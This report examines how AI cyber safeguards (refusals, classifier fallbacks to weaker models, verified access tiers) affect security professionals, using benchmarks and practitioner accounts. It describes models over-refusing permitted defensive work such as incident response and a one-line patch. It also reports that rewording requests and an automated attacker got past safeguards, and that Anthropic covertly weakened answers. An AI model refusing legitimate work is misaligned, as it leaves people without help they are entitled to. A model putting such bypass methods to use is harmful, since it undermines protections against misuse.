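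The two remaining closed models were more permissive, but not much better at distinguishing safe requests from risky ones. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4 per cent of the low-risk proofs of concept and 13 per cent of the high-risk ones. Opus 4.8 refused more of the low-risk ones (93 per cent) than of the high-risk ones (76 per cent). If Fable refuses a defender's request for a harmless crash file and the request falls back to Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 will therefore probably refuse it too.

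The three open-weight models, all from Chinese developers, almost never refused. GLM 5.3 answered all 1,290 requests, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused five and MiMo V2.6 Pro refused ten. They were no better at judging risk, since they were about as willing to write exploits as to explain code, but that hardly matters to a defender who only wants an answer.

These rates should be read with caution, partly because Saebo and colleagues ended a task as soon as a fallback occurred and recorded it as a refusal, whereas a real user would often have received an answer from an older model. They also ran each model only once, and pairs of ratings from their experts fell on opposite sides of the line between safe and risky about 18 per cent of the time. Most importantly, the rates depend on the benchmark's mix of tasks, which includes no log analysis, incident response or malware analysis. Someone who spends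 most of the day on those would probably see far fewer refusals than 62 per cent. Fable wasn't among the models tested, so the results don't directly test Anthropic's claims about Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

The researchers also tested whether explaining the reason for a request helps. They took 50 of the tasks and added a plausible context to each request, such as coursework, work on a security team or a penetration test for a client. GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek hardly changed. Opus 5.5 became less helpful, answering 39 of the 73 safe requests without the added context and between 27 and 37 with it, depending on the context. The 2024 student study found a change in the same direction, but some of the drop for Opus 5.5 could be chance because the test was run once on so few requests.

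GPT-5.6 Terra, by contrast, refused fewer risky requests when they included added context. It refused 42 of the 77 without context and between 16 and 39 with it. An unverified story given as context also helped the 2025 espionage group get past Claude's training.

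## How much ability a blocked user loses

When a filter stops a request, the user may get no answer, or a worse one from a fallback model. The user may also lose time to the interruption, even if they finish the job. The companies have published useful figures on the first two losses but almost nothing on lost time.

Most of the figures come from security benchmarks that Anthropic ran on its own models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so the difference between their scores would show how much the filter lowers performance. But their system card (Anthropic, 2026) gives security scores only for Mythos 5. Anthropic left out Fable 5 because the filter fired so consistently on these tests that Fable 5's performance was "nearly identical" to that of its fallback, Opus 4.8. Readers therefore have to infer Fable 5's scores from those of Opus 4.8, which has its own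 safeguards that greatly affect its scores.

| Test | Mythos 5, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards off | Opus 4.8, safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproduce a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% | 1.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: find a flaw without clues and use it to write to memory | 32.4% | 18.2% | 4.9% |
| Firefox 147: turn a known crash into a full working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% | 0% |
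| ExploitBench: average steps achieved towards an exploit, out of 16 | 10.75 | 5.56 | No figure, but the safeguards blocked "the vast majority" of exploit development |

The last column comes from Anthropic's earlier system card for Opus 4.8, where the scores with safeguards off are within a point of those shown here.

### Attack skill and defensive work

The Firefox 147 and ExploitBench tests measure a model's skill at carrying out attacks. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an older model found and has to read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. It can do this only by running its own code inside the browser's engine. Anthropic doesn't want the general public to have this ability, so a score of zero means the safeguard worked. Anthropic also intended the safeguard to block penetration testers, even though they could use the ability legitimately.

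CyberGym is harder to classify, but it is the closest of the four to the library maintainer's problem. The model gets a general description of a flaw in an open-source project and has to trigger it, much as the maintainer wants a file that triggers the bug in her email. Mythos 5 would succeed about 84 per cent of the time and an unfiltered Opus 4.8 about 78 per cent. Falling back to the weaker model would therefore lower her chance of success by only 6 points, while Opus 4.8's own safeguards would lower it by another 77.

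This also explains a figure that looks inconsistent with Anthropic's description. *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release*, a post by the cloud storage company Box that credits Anthropic's data, reports that Fable 5 scored 0.0 on both CyberGym and the Firefox test. Fable 5 would be expected to score zero if the test counted every block as a failure. A developer would get the same result on the API, where no fallback happens by default. A user of the Claude app would do about as badly if the fallback model's safeguards also blocked the request. Performance "nearly identical to Opus 4.8" therefore helps only people who can use Opus 4.8 with those safeguards relaxed.

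With its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 kept about a quarter of its unfiltered score on OSS-Fuzz, where it looks for flaws in fully patched software and tries to exploit them, but only about a hundredth on CyberGym, where the flaws are already known. This may be because a prompt that describes a vulnerability and asks for a way to trigger it looks more like an attack than an open-ended search does. Opus 4.7, the previous and less capable model, had reproduced 7.1 per cent of the CyberGym flaws with its safeguards on, more than Opus 4.8 did.

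The near-zero scores probably overstate the loss for some defenders. CyberGym gives no credit to a model that explains a flaw clearly but stops before producing the file, though a maintainer might learn most of what she needs from the explanation.

A user whose request goes to a weaker model may lose very little ability to find flaws. In Anthropic's tests for the September release, all with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 each found at least a crash in 79 or 80 per cent of OSS-Fuzz trials. They differed much more at exploitation, producing full Firefox exploits in 98.0, 88.4 and 52.4 per cent of trials respectively. Fable 5.1 still sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which had produced full exploits in 8.8 per cent. As long as the fallback stays the same, each new release widens the gap between the model a user pays for and the one that answers her blocked requests.

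A defender often doesn't need the full exploit. Someone deciding how soon to patch would usually take control of a processor register as proof that the flaw is serious. Opus 5 got at least that far in 87.2 per cent of the Firefox trials, close to Mythos 5's 90.0 per cent, and Opus 4.8 did so in 68.8 per cent. A red team that has to break into the client's network would still need the full exploit.

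The loss also depends on whether the user has the source code. Anthropic lets everyone use Opus 5 to search source code for flaws, and has allowed the same on Fable since version 5.1. Fable 5.1 still blocks that search in compiled programs because attackers are more likely to be working without the source, but many defenders work without it too. A consultant checking the software in a hospital's infusion pumps may have only the compiled version, and she would lose help that the maintainer keeps.

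Evidence on plainly defensive work is much thinner. Anthropic gave its models 61 dual-use and harmless requests in Claude Code, such as scanning a network or interpreting penetration test results, and ran each one ten times. Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.1 per cent of the time, Mythos Preview 91.1 per cent and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 92.9 per cent. The test seems mainly to measure whether a model is willing to help, and Anthropic apparently ran it without the filters that surround the released models, so the similar scores don't show that defenders lose nothing by falling back to another model. A later Anthropic test counted how many real defensive sessions the filter blocked but didn't grade the answers. Neither test shows how much worse an incident responder's work gets when the filter is on.

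Outside security, blocked users seem to lose little ability. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 with fallback still scored four points above Opus 4.8 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability.

### OpenAI's three levels of access

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* used sample prompts rather than scores to compare three access levels: the default GPT-5.5, the same model for verified defenders, and a specialised version for a small group who do authorised attack testing.

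In the first prompt, the user asks for a working demonstration of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, so a defender can test a fix. On the default model, either the filter flags the chat or the model declines to write the exploit and offers substitutes, such as a version scanner or rules for searching logs. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes a vulnerable test server, an exploit and instructions.

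The second prompt asks for the exploit to run a harmless command on a live website. This time the verified defender gets only an offer to check which of her own systems are exposed. GPT-5.5-Cyber builds the attack and tries it on the local test server.

OpenAI chose these examples, so they can't show how often each level refuses, but they suggest that its users mostly lose permission rather than ability. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and didn't expect it to beat the ordinary model on every security test, so a security professional who moves up a level gets roughly the same skill with fewer refusals. At Anthropic, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable blocks. A professional who moves from Fable to Mythos has those requests answered by a model that is ten times as likely to finish a Firefox exploit.

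A more permissive model can be more useful than a more capable one. In Anthropic's ExploitBench comparison, GPT-5.5 completed an average of 4.44 of 16 steps, less than half of Mythos 5's average. A penetration tester using GPT-5.5-Cyber could still get further than one whose requests Fable refuses.

### Time lost to interruptions

No published study seems to measure how much time security professionals lose to blocks. The nearest measurement comes from ExploitBench, where Fable's filter took an average of 27 turns to intervene. Each attempt could last 300 turns, so the filter usually intervened in the first tenth of the permitted run. That limits wasted computing, but the number of turns doesn't measure how much time a user loses.

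Switching to another model partway through a task may do little harm to the result. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Fable 5 system card, reports that 20.9 per cent of Fable's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, hit a refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable still scored only slightly below Mythos on almost all the coding tests. An automated agent carries straight on after a handover, but a person may stop to read the notice, wonder whether to trust the new model's work, and redo part of it.

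A blocked defender may also reword her request. Anthropic had an automated attacker try to get models to complete a set of fairly short attack tasks. The attacker had up to 400 turns and could rewind the conversation after a block. With the default safeguards on, it got Opus 4.8 to complete 57 per cent of the tasks, but Fable 5 only 5 per cent. Opus 4.8's safeguards therefore don't always hold against persistent attempts, despite its near-zero benchmark scores. A defender might get some answers this way, but it would take time, and repeated attempts to get round a filter could look like misuse to anyone reviewing her account.

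### How blocks affect overall success

A simple formula combines the loss from blocks with the quality of the fallback. If *b* is the share of tasks that the filter blocks, *F* the success rate of the full model and *B* that of the fallback, the user's overall success rate *V* is

*V* = (1 − *b*)*F* + *bB*

Suppose, for illustration, that the filter blocks 30 per cent of tasks, the full model succeeds on 80 per cent and the fallback on 60 per cent. Overall success falls from 80 to 74 per cent. Without a fallback, *B* is zero and success falls to 56 per cent. A rival model that never refuses and succeeds on 65 per cent of tasks would be worse than the filtered model with a fallback, but better than the filtered model without one.

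In the formula, *B* should be the fallback's success rate on the requests it receives, including any it refuses. If Opus 4.8 treats most of a defender's blocked requests as it treated CyberGym, *B* is close to zero and she is in the second situation, even though the app has switched her to another model.

The example also assumes that the filter blocks easy and hard tasks at the same rate, which it probably doesn't. In another invented set of 100 tasks, 70 are easy and 30 are hard. The full model solves 60 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, while the fallback solves 58 easy tasks but only 2 hard ones. Their overall success rates are still 80 and 60 per cent, and the filter still blocks 30 tasks.

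| Which 30 tasks the filter blocks | Solved with fallback | Solved without fallback |
|---|---|---|
| An even mix | 74 | 56 |
| All the hard ones | 62 | 60 |
| Only easy ones | 79 | 54 |

When blocked tasks fall back to a weaker model, users lose much more ability from blocks on hard tasks than on easy ones, because the weaker model can't do the hard tasks. That loss is enough to make the rival, at 65, the better choice. Without a fallback, users lose more from blocks on easy tasks, since the full model would have solved nearly all of them.

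A blocked user probably loses a lot of ability on some tasks and little on others. The loss seems large in exploit development, which Anthropic blocks deliberately and where Opus 4.8 is far behind Mythos. It is probably smaller in routine coding and debugging, where Anthropic's new classifier began flagging more harmless requests in July. Opus 4.8 can presumably handle most of those requests, so app users would lose little except time, but a developer who hadn't set up a fallback would lose work that Opus 4.8 could easily have done.

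### What to compare a blocked user with

All of these comparisons assume that the user would otherwise have had the unrestricted model. Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the June system card. He argues that Anthropic was never going to give the public Mythos, so the alternative to Fable was Opus 4.8. He says people who complained about falling back to Opus 4.8 for 5 per cent of the time should compare that with using it 100 per cent of the time. He wants Anthropic to reduce the rate to 1 per cent and then 0.1 per cent, and he accepts that stopping cyber misuse means downgrading a lot of legitimate work. But he thinks having Fable most of the time is much better than not having it at all.

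The formula partly supports him. Fable with fallback beats Opus alone by (1 − *b*)(*F* − *B*), which can't be negative if Fable is at least as good as Opus. A user whose security requests all fall back is no worse off than she was with Opus, and she still gets Fable for everything else. Anyone who dislikes the arrangement can select Opus from the start.

A blocked professional could reply that this leaves out the interruptions. Suppose the filter blocks 90 per cent of her tasks. With the same illustrative success rates of 80 per cent for Fable and 60 per cent for Opus, Fable's overall advantage shrinks to 2 percentage points. If each interruption cut her chance of finishing a blocked task from 60 to 57 per cent, she would do better to use Opus throughout. If the filter blocked only 5 per cent of her tasks, no realistic interruption would cancel out Fable's advantage. Mowshowitz had set off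 the filter only by asking Fable about its own system card, so his experience was closer to the 5 per cent case.

The argument is also weaker for developers on the API. Under the same assumed success rates, Fable without a fallback does worse than Opus once the filter blocks more than a quarter of tasks. Developers can avoid this by setting up a fallback, but only if they know they need one.

Mowshowitz argued in June that Fable could not leave a blocked user worse off than the ordinary alternative. Her best reply may be that the alternative has since improved. In July, Anthropic released Opus 5, which Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* described as substantially stronger than Opus 4.8 across the board. Fable 5.1 arrived in September with a filter that was more likely to trigger than Opus 5's, and it still handed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Some requests that Opus 5 would have answered must therefore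 have gone to Opus 4.8 when a user chose the more expensive Fable. On those requests, choosing Fable left her worse off than choosing Opus 5.

Organisations doing beneficial security work can now apply for Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A consultancy bidding against a competitor that already has access should compare what it has with the unrestricted model. Mowshowitz's baseline is the right one for judging whether the release of Fable 5 made defenders worse off, and it probably didn't for most people using the app in June. A professional choosing a tool now has more to compare, including Opus 5, verified access and what other companies allow.

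## What security professionals say about refusals

The security professionals who describe refusals in the most detail were mostly doing ordinary defensive work, such as investigating an incident, reviewing code or fixing a flaw. Some of them think highly of the models that refused them. Their accounts show how refusals interfere with their work, but they are too few, and come from too narrow a group, to show how often this happens.

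### Filters that react to the subject

Rob T. Lee is chief AI officer and chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. In his first tests of Fable 5, the system passed his routine incident response, detection and basic forensics tasks to Opus 4.8, according to CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026), published on launch day. CSO Online concluded that if other testers found the same, the filter was probably detecting security as a subject without distinguishing harmless requests from malicious ones.

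Anthropic classifies incident response as benign in its published categories, so Lee seems to have run into either mistakes or the safety margin, but he couldn't tell which. He could still get answers from Opus 4.8, though CSO Online doesn't report whether they were worse.

Sean O'Connor, who hosts a SANS programme on threat analysis, spent weeks using Fable with Thomas Roccia, a longtime Microsoft threat researcher who founded the AI security company Security Break. O'Connor (2026) recounts in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review* that anything with even a hint of cybersecurity sent them back to Opus 4.8. Roccia compared it to a cement wall and said that even some questions unrelated to security triggered the switch. When he asked Fable to review a tool that scans dark-web sites, the switch was immediate.

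O'Connor's is the strongest first-hand account because it rests on weeks of use. Fable 5 was available for only three days before the June shutdown, so most of those weeks were probably in July, when the stricter classifier was running. But blocking the scanner is less clearly a mistake than blocking Lee's forensics, because Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests in the category that includes scanning. Blocks on questions unrelated to security would be much harder to defend, though O'Connor gives no example of one.

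Paul Giorgi, vice president of global engineering at the threat-detection company ExtraHop, describes a lab exercise in which his team asked AI agents to investigate whether someone was exploiting a flaw in Windows' DNS software, which translates website names into network addresses. The team gave the flaw's CVE number, its identifier in the public catalogue of known flaws, and asked about signs of an attack. Many models refused, according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The team then reworded the request, describing the problem as a server making connections it had no reason to make and setting out the investigation step by step. Most models completed that version, but one major model refused whatever the team tried.

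The team changed the wording and the structure together, so the exercise can't show which change mattered. Still, the responses changed while the purpose stayed the same, which suggests that many of the models were reacting to how the request looked. Giorgi named no models and gave no counts, so outsiders can't repeat the exercise or check whether newer versions behave differently.

### Work that the companies mean to block

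Some complaints are about the rules themselves. Trying to reproduce a flaw is one of the practices that safeguards stop most often. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from late July, Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, argues that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without doing this. For example, an attacker may have no practical way to reach the faulty code, or the flaw may appear only in a rare configuration. A controlled attack shows how bad the consequences would be and how urgently the developers need a patch. Repeating it after the fix shows whether the patch works.

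The library maintainer wants her malformed image file for these reasons. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research behind the June export controls, made a similar point. According to O'Connor, she called what Fable had done for the Amazon researchers the "find, fix, and test" loop that defenders run every day.

The benchmark by Saebo and colleagues suggests that the strictest models refuse such demonstrations as a matter of policy. If so, a more accurate filter wouldn't solve Anley's problem, and the companies would have to change the policy or exempt people like him from it.

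InternetUA also reports that unnamed people in the industry complain about inconsistent responses. They say the same request can get a detailed answer one day, one shortened for safety on another and a flat refusal on a third, even after the user has passed verification. The article doesn't tie the complaint to a particular model, so the cause is hard to identify. A model's replies vary between attempts, so it might answer a borderline request once and refuse it another time. The rest of the conversation may also affect the result, or the company may have adjusted its filter between attempts.

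Whatever the cause, inconsistent refusals make work harder to plan than a strict but consistent rule does. A consultant who knows that a model always refuses exploit work can plan to do that part herself. If the model helped her on Monday, she may promise a client results by Friday and then find on Thursday that it won't continue.

### Stopped partway through a job

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, Herman Õunapuu writes as a product engineer, not a security specialist. He had asked Claude Code, half seriously, whether his own project had any security problems that would be easy to fix. It found a simple oversight that needed a one-line change, but when he told it to go ahead, the safeguards stopped the job.

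Anthropic's help page lists patching known issues among the things ordinary users can do, so the refusal looks like a mistake under the company's own rules. The filter may have blocked the request to fix the flaw because of the earlier description of it. The practical loss was probably small, since a senior engineer can presumably write a one-line fix himself. He seems angry mostly because he finds it absurd that a tool would find a flaw in his product and then refuse to fix it.

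Õunapuu complains about another kind of block in the same post. When a popular exploit affects software he uses, he wants to know whether attackers could adapt the published demonstration for use against his services. He says Claude refuses and points him to an older model, which also tries to stop him. This block is probably deliberate, because Anthropic treats exploit development as high-risk dual use. He is equally angry about both blocks, but better engineering would remove only the first. He eventually used an open-weight model to confirm and fix the flaw.

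A blogger who writes as a red teamer had a milder experience in April, probably with Opus 4.7, which had just come out with new safeguards. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026), he says Claude Code blocked his request for help finding interesting patterns in new configuration options for git hooks. Git hooks are scripts that run automatically when a programmer takes certain actions in git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. The error message he reproduces gave him the option to edit his last message or start a new session for a different task, and suggested an older model if the refusals continued.

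An incident responder who has to start again several hours into an investigation loses much more than someone who has asked one question about git, because a new session begins without the logs the model has read or the explanations it has ruled out. Box anticipated this problem in June and advised security teams to send obvious security work to Opus 4.8 from the start, so that the switch wouldn't come in the middle of a task.

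### Being treated as a suspect

In the same error message, Anthropic told the red teamer that his request, which was about configuration options, "appears to violate our Usage Policy". He was surprised but took it fairly calmly. He applied for verification, was approved a few days later, and compared the scheme to the checks banks make on new customers.

Õunapuu was much less forgiving, and resented having to seek approval and show identification to protect a service he runs. He pointed out that criminals don't apply for approval, because they can use models without safeguards. He added that nobody asks him for a government ID when he buys a knife, although he could seriously hurt someone with it. A knife is a poor comparison for a tool that has already been used to help run an espionage campaign. His point about criminals is harder to dismiss, because the open-weight models in the benchmark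 by Saebo and colleagues almost never refused.

Penetration testers may have written permission for work that a model refuses. Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, writes in its commentary *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that authorised red teaming can trigger a vendor's policy even under contract. The firm concludes that vendors have set their safeguards for the average consumer and that these are poorly suited to regulated professional work. However, a model's filter cannot check that a tester's contract is genuine.

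### Professionals who accept the trade-off

O'Connor and Roccia constantly ran into the filter but still call Fable a strong model. They found that it needed far less careful prompting than Opus 4.8. O'Connor called it the "easy button", but recommended it for people whose work is unrelated to security.

In Box's security commentary, the writer went further and called Fable 5 "a well-executed release". The writer approved of restricting the riskiest abilities first and widening access gradually, but thought Anthropic defined "defender" too narrowly. The writer had spent an evening with the announcement, test results and early coverage, but hadn't yet had to work under the policy.

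Douglas McKee, director of vulnerability intelligence at the security company Rapid7, also accepted the division between the two models. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, he expected Fable to become "the everyday workhorse" and Mythos to remain a power tool for vetted teams. He added the condition that Anthropic must keep getting Mythos-class models to vetted defenders.

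Other professionals accept the reason for refusals but think models now refuse too much. *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, a post on the IT company WWT's site, acknowledges that a model with its refusals removed is a very capable attacker. It objects to blanket refusals on hosted models because they stop defenders, while determined attackers use other models.

In *The safety penalty*, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, says that when a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware, the analyst has to do it by hand, perhaps during a live attack. Talos thinks this was worth accepting while the leading models were far ahead of the open-weight ones, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning while the safeguards have become tighter. If this is right, professionals could grow less patient even if the number of refusals stayed the same. Talos advises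 security teams to measure their own refusal rates but publishes none itself.

The open letter of June 2026 asked for the export controls to be lifted, which would bring Fable back with its filters still in place, so it was not a protest against refusals. O'Connor puts the number of signatories at 76, and Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, at roughly 100. Many of them presumably thought a filtered Fable was better than none, though others may have signed because they objected to the ban on principle.

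Alger (2026), in *Security Experts Discuss the Claude Fable 5 Launch*, collected comments from executives at the security and data-management companies Darktrace, AvePoint and Keeper Security three days after the model's release. None reported a refusal, but this is hard to interpret because none mentioned having used the model. Each recommended the kind of protection that their own company sells.

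### How much weight the accounts can bear

People who have had trouble with a product are more likely to write about it, so posts can greatly overstate how common trouble is. If a tenth of security users had serious trouble with refusals, and each of them were ten times as likely as other users to post about the model, just over half of the posts would come from people with serious trouble.

Professionals also have reasons to keep quiet about refusals. A penetration tester can't easily publish a refused prompt that describes a client's network, and a researcher won't want to reveal an unpatched flaw. Some may also worry about drawing attention to their accounts. Public complaints could therefore leave out some of the most serious cases, even while they exaggerate how common problems are.

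| Speaker | Model | What they published about the request | Line of business |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | Fable 5 | Kinds of task | Security training |
| O'Connor and Roccia | Fable 5 | One task, described briefly | Security training; AI threat intelligence |
| Giorgi | Not named | Two versions, described briefly | Threat detection |
| Anley | Not named | No specific request | Security consulting |
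| Õunapuu | Claude Code, version not named | A short description | Product engineering |
| Red-team blogger | Probably Opus 4.7 | A short description and the full error message | Red teaming |

The missing prompts matter because a short description can hide what triggered the filter. Attackers can abuse git hooks to run code on a programmer's machine, so a red teamer who asks for "interesting" hook patterns may well want ones that would be useful in an attack, even though the question sounds harmless. If so, Anthropic may have intended the block. Õunapuu's one-line fix is a more convincing example because it's hard to think of a version of that request that would help an attacker much.

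Several of the speakers also have something to sell. ExtraHop's chief executive told TechTarget that defenders shouldn't be tied to a single AI provider, in an article about security companies building products that can switch between models. Giorgi's story about refusals supports that argument. The story could still be true, and people who test models for a living are likely to notice refusals first. But because of that commercial interest, reporters would probably never have heard about an exercise in which no model refused.

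The accounts also overlap, so there are fewer separate cases than articles. Lee and O'Connor both work with SANS. Box's remark that Fable rerouted ordinary defensive work comes from a SANS researcher's initial testing, which is almost certainly Lee's, so two articles rest on one person's first impressions. TechTarget and Talos both rely on the refusals that the AI company Hugging Face encountered while investigating a break-in.

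To find out how common each complaint is, researchers would have to survey a random sample of security staff, including people who rarely use these models or have given up on them. It would be most useful to ask how many security requests respondents made in the past week, how many the system declined or rerouted, and how they finished the work. Anyone who has been refused once could answer yes to a broader question such as "Have AI safeguards hindered your work?" Researchers could then interview some respondents with the session logs open, so that someone other than the complainant could see the prompt while the client's secrets stayed private.

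## Why users' reports and providers' figures differ

A model's safeguards can constantly get in a security professional's way even if the company is right that they rarely trigger across all its users. Anthropic's under-5-per-cent figure for Fable 5, for example, includes many people who never ask about exploits.

Suppose a company records 100,000 sessions, 3 per cent of them security work. Half of the security sessions fall back to a weaker model, as do 1 per cent of the rest. That makes 1,500 fallbacks in security sessions and 970 elsewhere, so the overall rate is about 2.5 per cent, even though security users see fallbacks in half of their sessions on average.

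The overall rate can be low even when the rate for a small group is very high. In this example, if the filter stopped every security session and no others, the overall rate would be only 3 per cent. The overall rate can also fall without helping security users. If the company cut the rate from 1 to 0.2 per cent for everyone else and left it unchanged for security users, total fallbacks would drop by almost a third.

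Something like this seems to have happened in biology. According to AIChief, Anthropic admitted to The Verge that Fable 5's biology safeguards were so broad that the model was nearly useless even for basic biology questions. The under-5-per-cent average also covered those safeguards.

The evidence for security is weaker. Daniel Vaughan (2026), who blogs about OpenAI's Codex, collected complaints about false positives from the tool's public issue tracker and concluded that they came disproportionately from security professionals and infrastructure engineers. In one complaint, a user says that GPT-5.6's classifiers made the Codex app "operationally unusable" for defensive work. But people choose whether to file these complaints, so we can't use them to estimate how often false positives occur.

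Agents widen the gap because a provider may count requests while the user counts finished jobs. If each step of a 50-step run has a 2 per cent chance of being blocked, and any block ends the run, about 64 per cent of runs stop early (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Over 100 runs, the provider would log about 3,200 steps and 64 blocks, a rate of 2 per cent, while the user would have 36 finished jobs. For 90 of the 100 runs to finish, the provider would have to cut the block rate per step to about 0.2 per cent. In practice, blocks probably cluster in runs that contain alarming material, so fewer runs would fail, but the same people would be blocked repeatedly.

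### The Codex rerouting of February 2026

Differences in counting don't explain every dispute. In February 2026, some Codex users couldn't tell whether a safeguard had affected them at all.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that while it calibrated its filters, they might affect developers and security professionals. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, describes what happened to a Pro subscriber a week later, on 12 February. The subscriber had been using the model since the morning when it suddenly became much slower and its output felt very different. The subscriber then turned on Codex's detailed logs and found that the answers were coming from GPT-5.2, an older model.

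Soon afterward, a Hacker News commenter called connorshinn wrote that a bug at OpenAI had mistakenly flagged some users for cyber abuse. The commenter added that the bug seemed to be fixed and that most people didn't need to do anything to keep using the new model. But the Pro subscriber later reported being rerouted again, despite having verified their identity on OpenAI's page for security users. Either the fix was incomplete or something else had triggered the filter.

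It isn't clear how many people the bug affected. The commenter wrote only of "some users", and the OpenAI notice that users shared gave instructions for regaining access but not the number of people affected.

OpenAI planned to notify users throughout Codex when it rerouted their requests, according to a post in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on the company's forum. By late April, users could see a notice in the product and the name of the answering model in the logs, according to Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026). By then, OpenAI could also reroute all of an account's requests after repeated flags. Mistakes continued, though, and one user reported a flag during routine work on a user interface. OpenAI's collaborators replied that the report would help them tune the classifier.

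Before the notices arrived, users had to guess why the model had changed. The person who posted OpenAI's notice in the forum thread accused the company of using false cybersecurity alarms to take access away, and suspected it of secretly testing different models on subscribers. The post offered no evidence for either theory, but a user who sees only the change can't easily rule them out.

Slowness was a poor sign of rerouting, because another user in the thread had found GPT-5.3-Codex itself about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day. There were also ordinary outages that week. On 10 February, a shortage of capacity for GPT-5.2 caused errors on paid ChatGPT plans for about 105 minutes (OpenAI, 2026). Two days later, a faulty update made ChatGPT reject many requests for 20 minutes and disrupted some Codex operations (OpenAI, 2026). That outage began 39 minutes after the subscriber's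 log entry, so it can't explain the change of model. But someone who ran into errors later that afternoon, just after reading about the rerouting, could easily have blamed the safeguards.

### The same symptoms from different causes

Claude Code users complained for weeks in the spring of 2026 that the tool had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes, none of which was a safeguard. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning. It had introduced a bug that made the model keep forgetting its earlier reasoning after a session sat idle for an hour. It had also told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse.

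Anthropic introduced the instruction to be brief on 16 April alongside Opus 4.7, which also brought new cyber safeguards, and withdrew the instruction four days later. A penetration tester who got poor answers from Opus 4.7 that week would have had good reason to suspect the safeguards, but the instruction could well have been the cause.

Users were right that the tool had got worse, even if they couldn't know why. Anthropic's staff and its standard tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. The instruction to be brief had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the company found that it had made the tool worse only after running a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. A provider's clean test results are therefore fairly weak evidence against a complaint.

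Usage limits are another example, because two different problems would have looked much the same to users. Anthropic believes the forgetting bug also made some users' limits run out faster than expected. Codex users reported the same symptom, but OpenAI traced some of their cases to its abuse and fraud prevention systems, which had wrongly restricted certain accounts.

Sometimes both the complaint and the measurement are accurate. In autumn 2025, Codex users said tasks were taking much longer. OpenAI's Codex team investigated, and *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that response times had improved. But in a few of the sessions users sent in, the model kept retrying tasks with longer time limits, so a job could take longer even though the system was responding faster.

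Users can also mistake an error for a policy. From 12 October 2026, Codex users reported warnings and bans for "cyber abuse", including one user who had been reverse engineering Samsung televisions. On 26 October, an engineer at OpenAI described the blocks as "mostly accidental" and promised a fix, according to *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, a news report on the site VPNLab.io. The blocks were real, but OpenAI allows reverse engineering with Codex, so users who saw them as a crackdown were probably wrong about the company's intention.

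### Anthropic's invisible limits

The safeguard that Anthropic hid from Fable 5's users in June 2026 applied to frontier AI development, not security work. The model still answered the affected requests, but with what the system card called "interventions to limit Claude's effectiveness". Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. That share could still matter a lot to frontier AI developers. If their requests made up 0.3 per cent of traffic, for example, the safeguard would weaken one in ten of the answers they received.

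Anthropic reversed the decision within days. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, as cyber requests already did. The company explained its original reasoning in a statement that AIChief quotes: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". Someone who sees every block can keep rewording a request until it gets through. A visible filter has to be broader to catch those rewordings, so it also stops more harmless requests. Anthropic said that an invisible filter could be narrower, and that this let it release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now called this the wrong trade-off and warned that users might see more false positives after the change.

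The point about probing is reasonable, but it would have been hard to check whether false positives were rare. A researcher who didn't know her answer had been deliberately weakened couldn't report the mistake, so Anthropic would have missed many of the complaints that could have corrected its estimate. The policy was also hard to reconcile with the April post on Claude Code, in which the company assured users that it never intentionally degraded its models.

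Complaints are also a poor way to judge the reversal. Visible fallbacks will probably produce more complaints than hidden limits did, even if Opus 4.8 gives better answers than a deliberately weakened Fable.

### Losses that users don't notice

Users can also underestimate how much they have lost. The outcry over Fable's hidden limits concerned a policy that Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, described as "tucked away in their system card". People seem to have learned of the limits by reading about them rather than by noticing weak answers, though they had had access to the model for only a day or two.

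Usage limits, like safeguards, may cause a weaker model to answer without the user knowing. According to Daniel Vaughan's *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (2026), ChatGPT Plus subscribers who had sent 160 messages to GPT-5.5 within three hours got a smaller model without notice. Vaughan thinks the same happened to Codex users who logged in through ChatGPT, but this is less certain because the OpenAI help page he cites is about ChatGPT.

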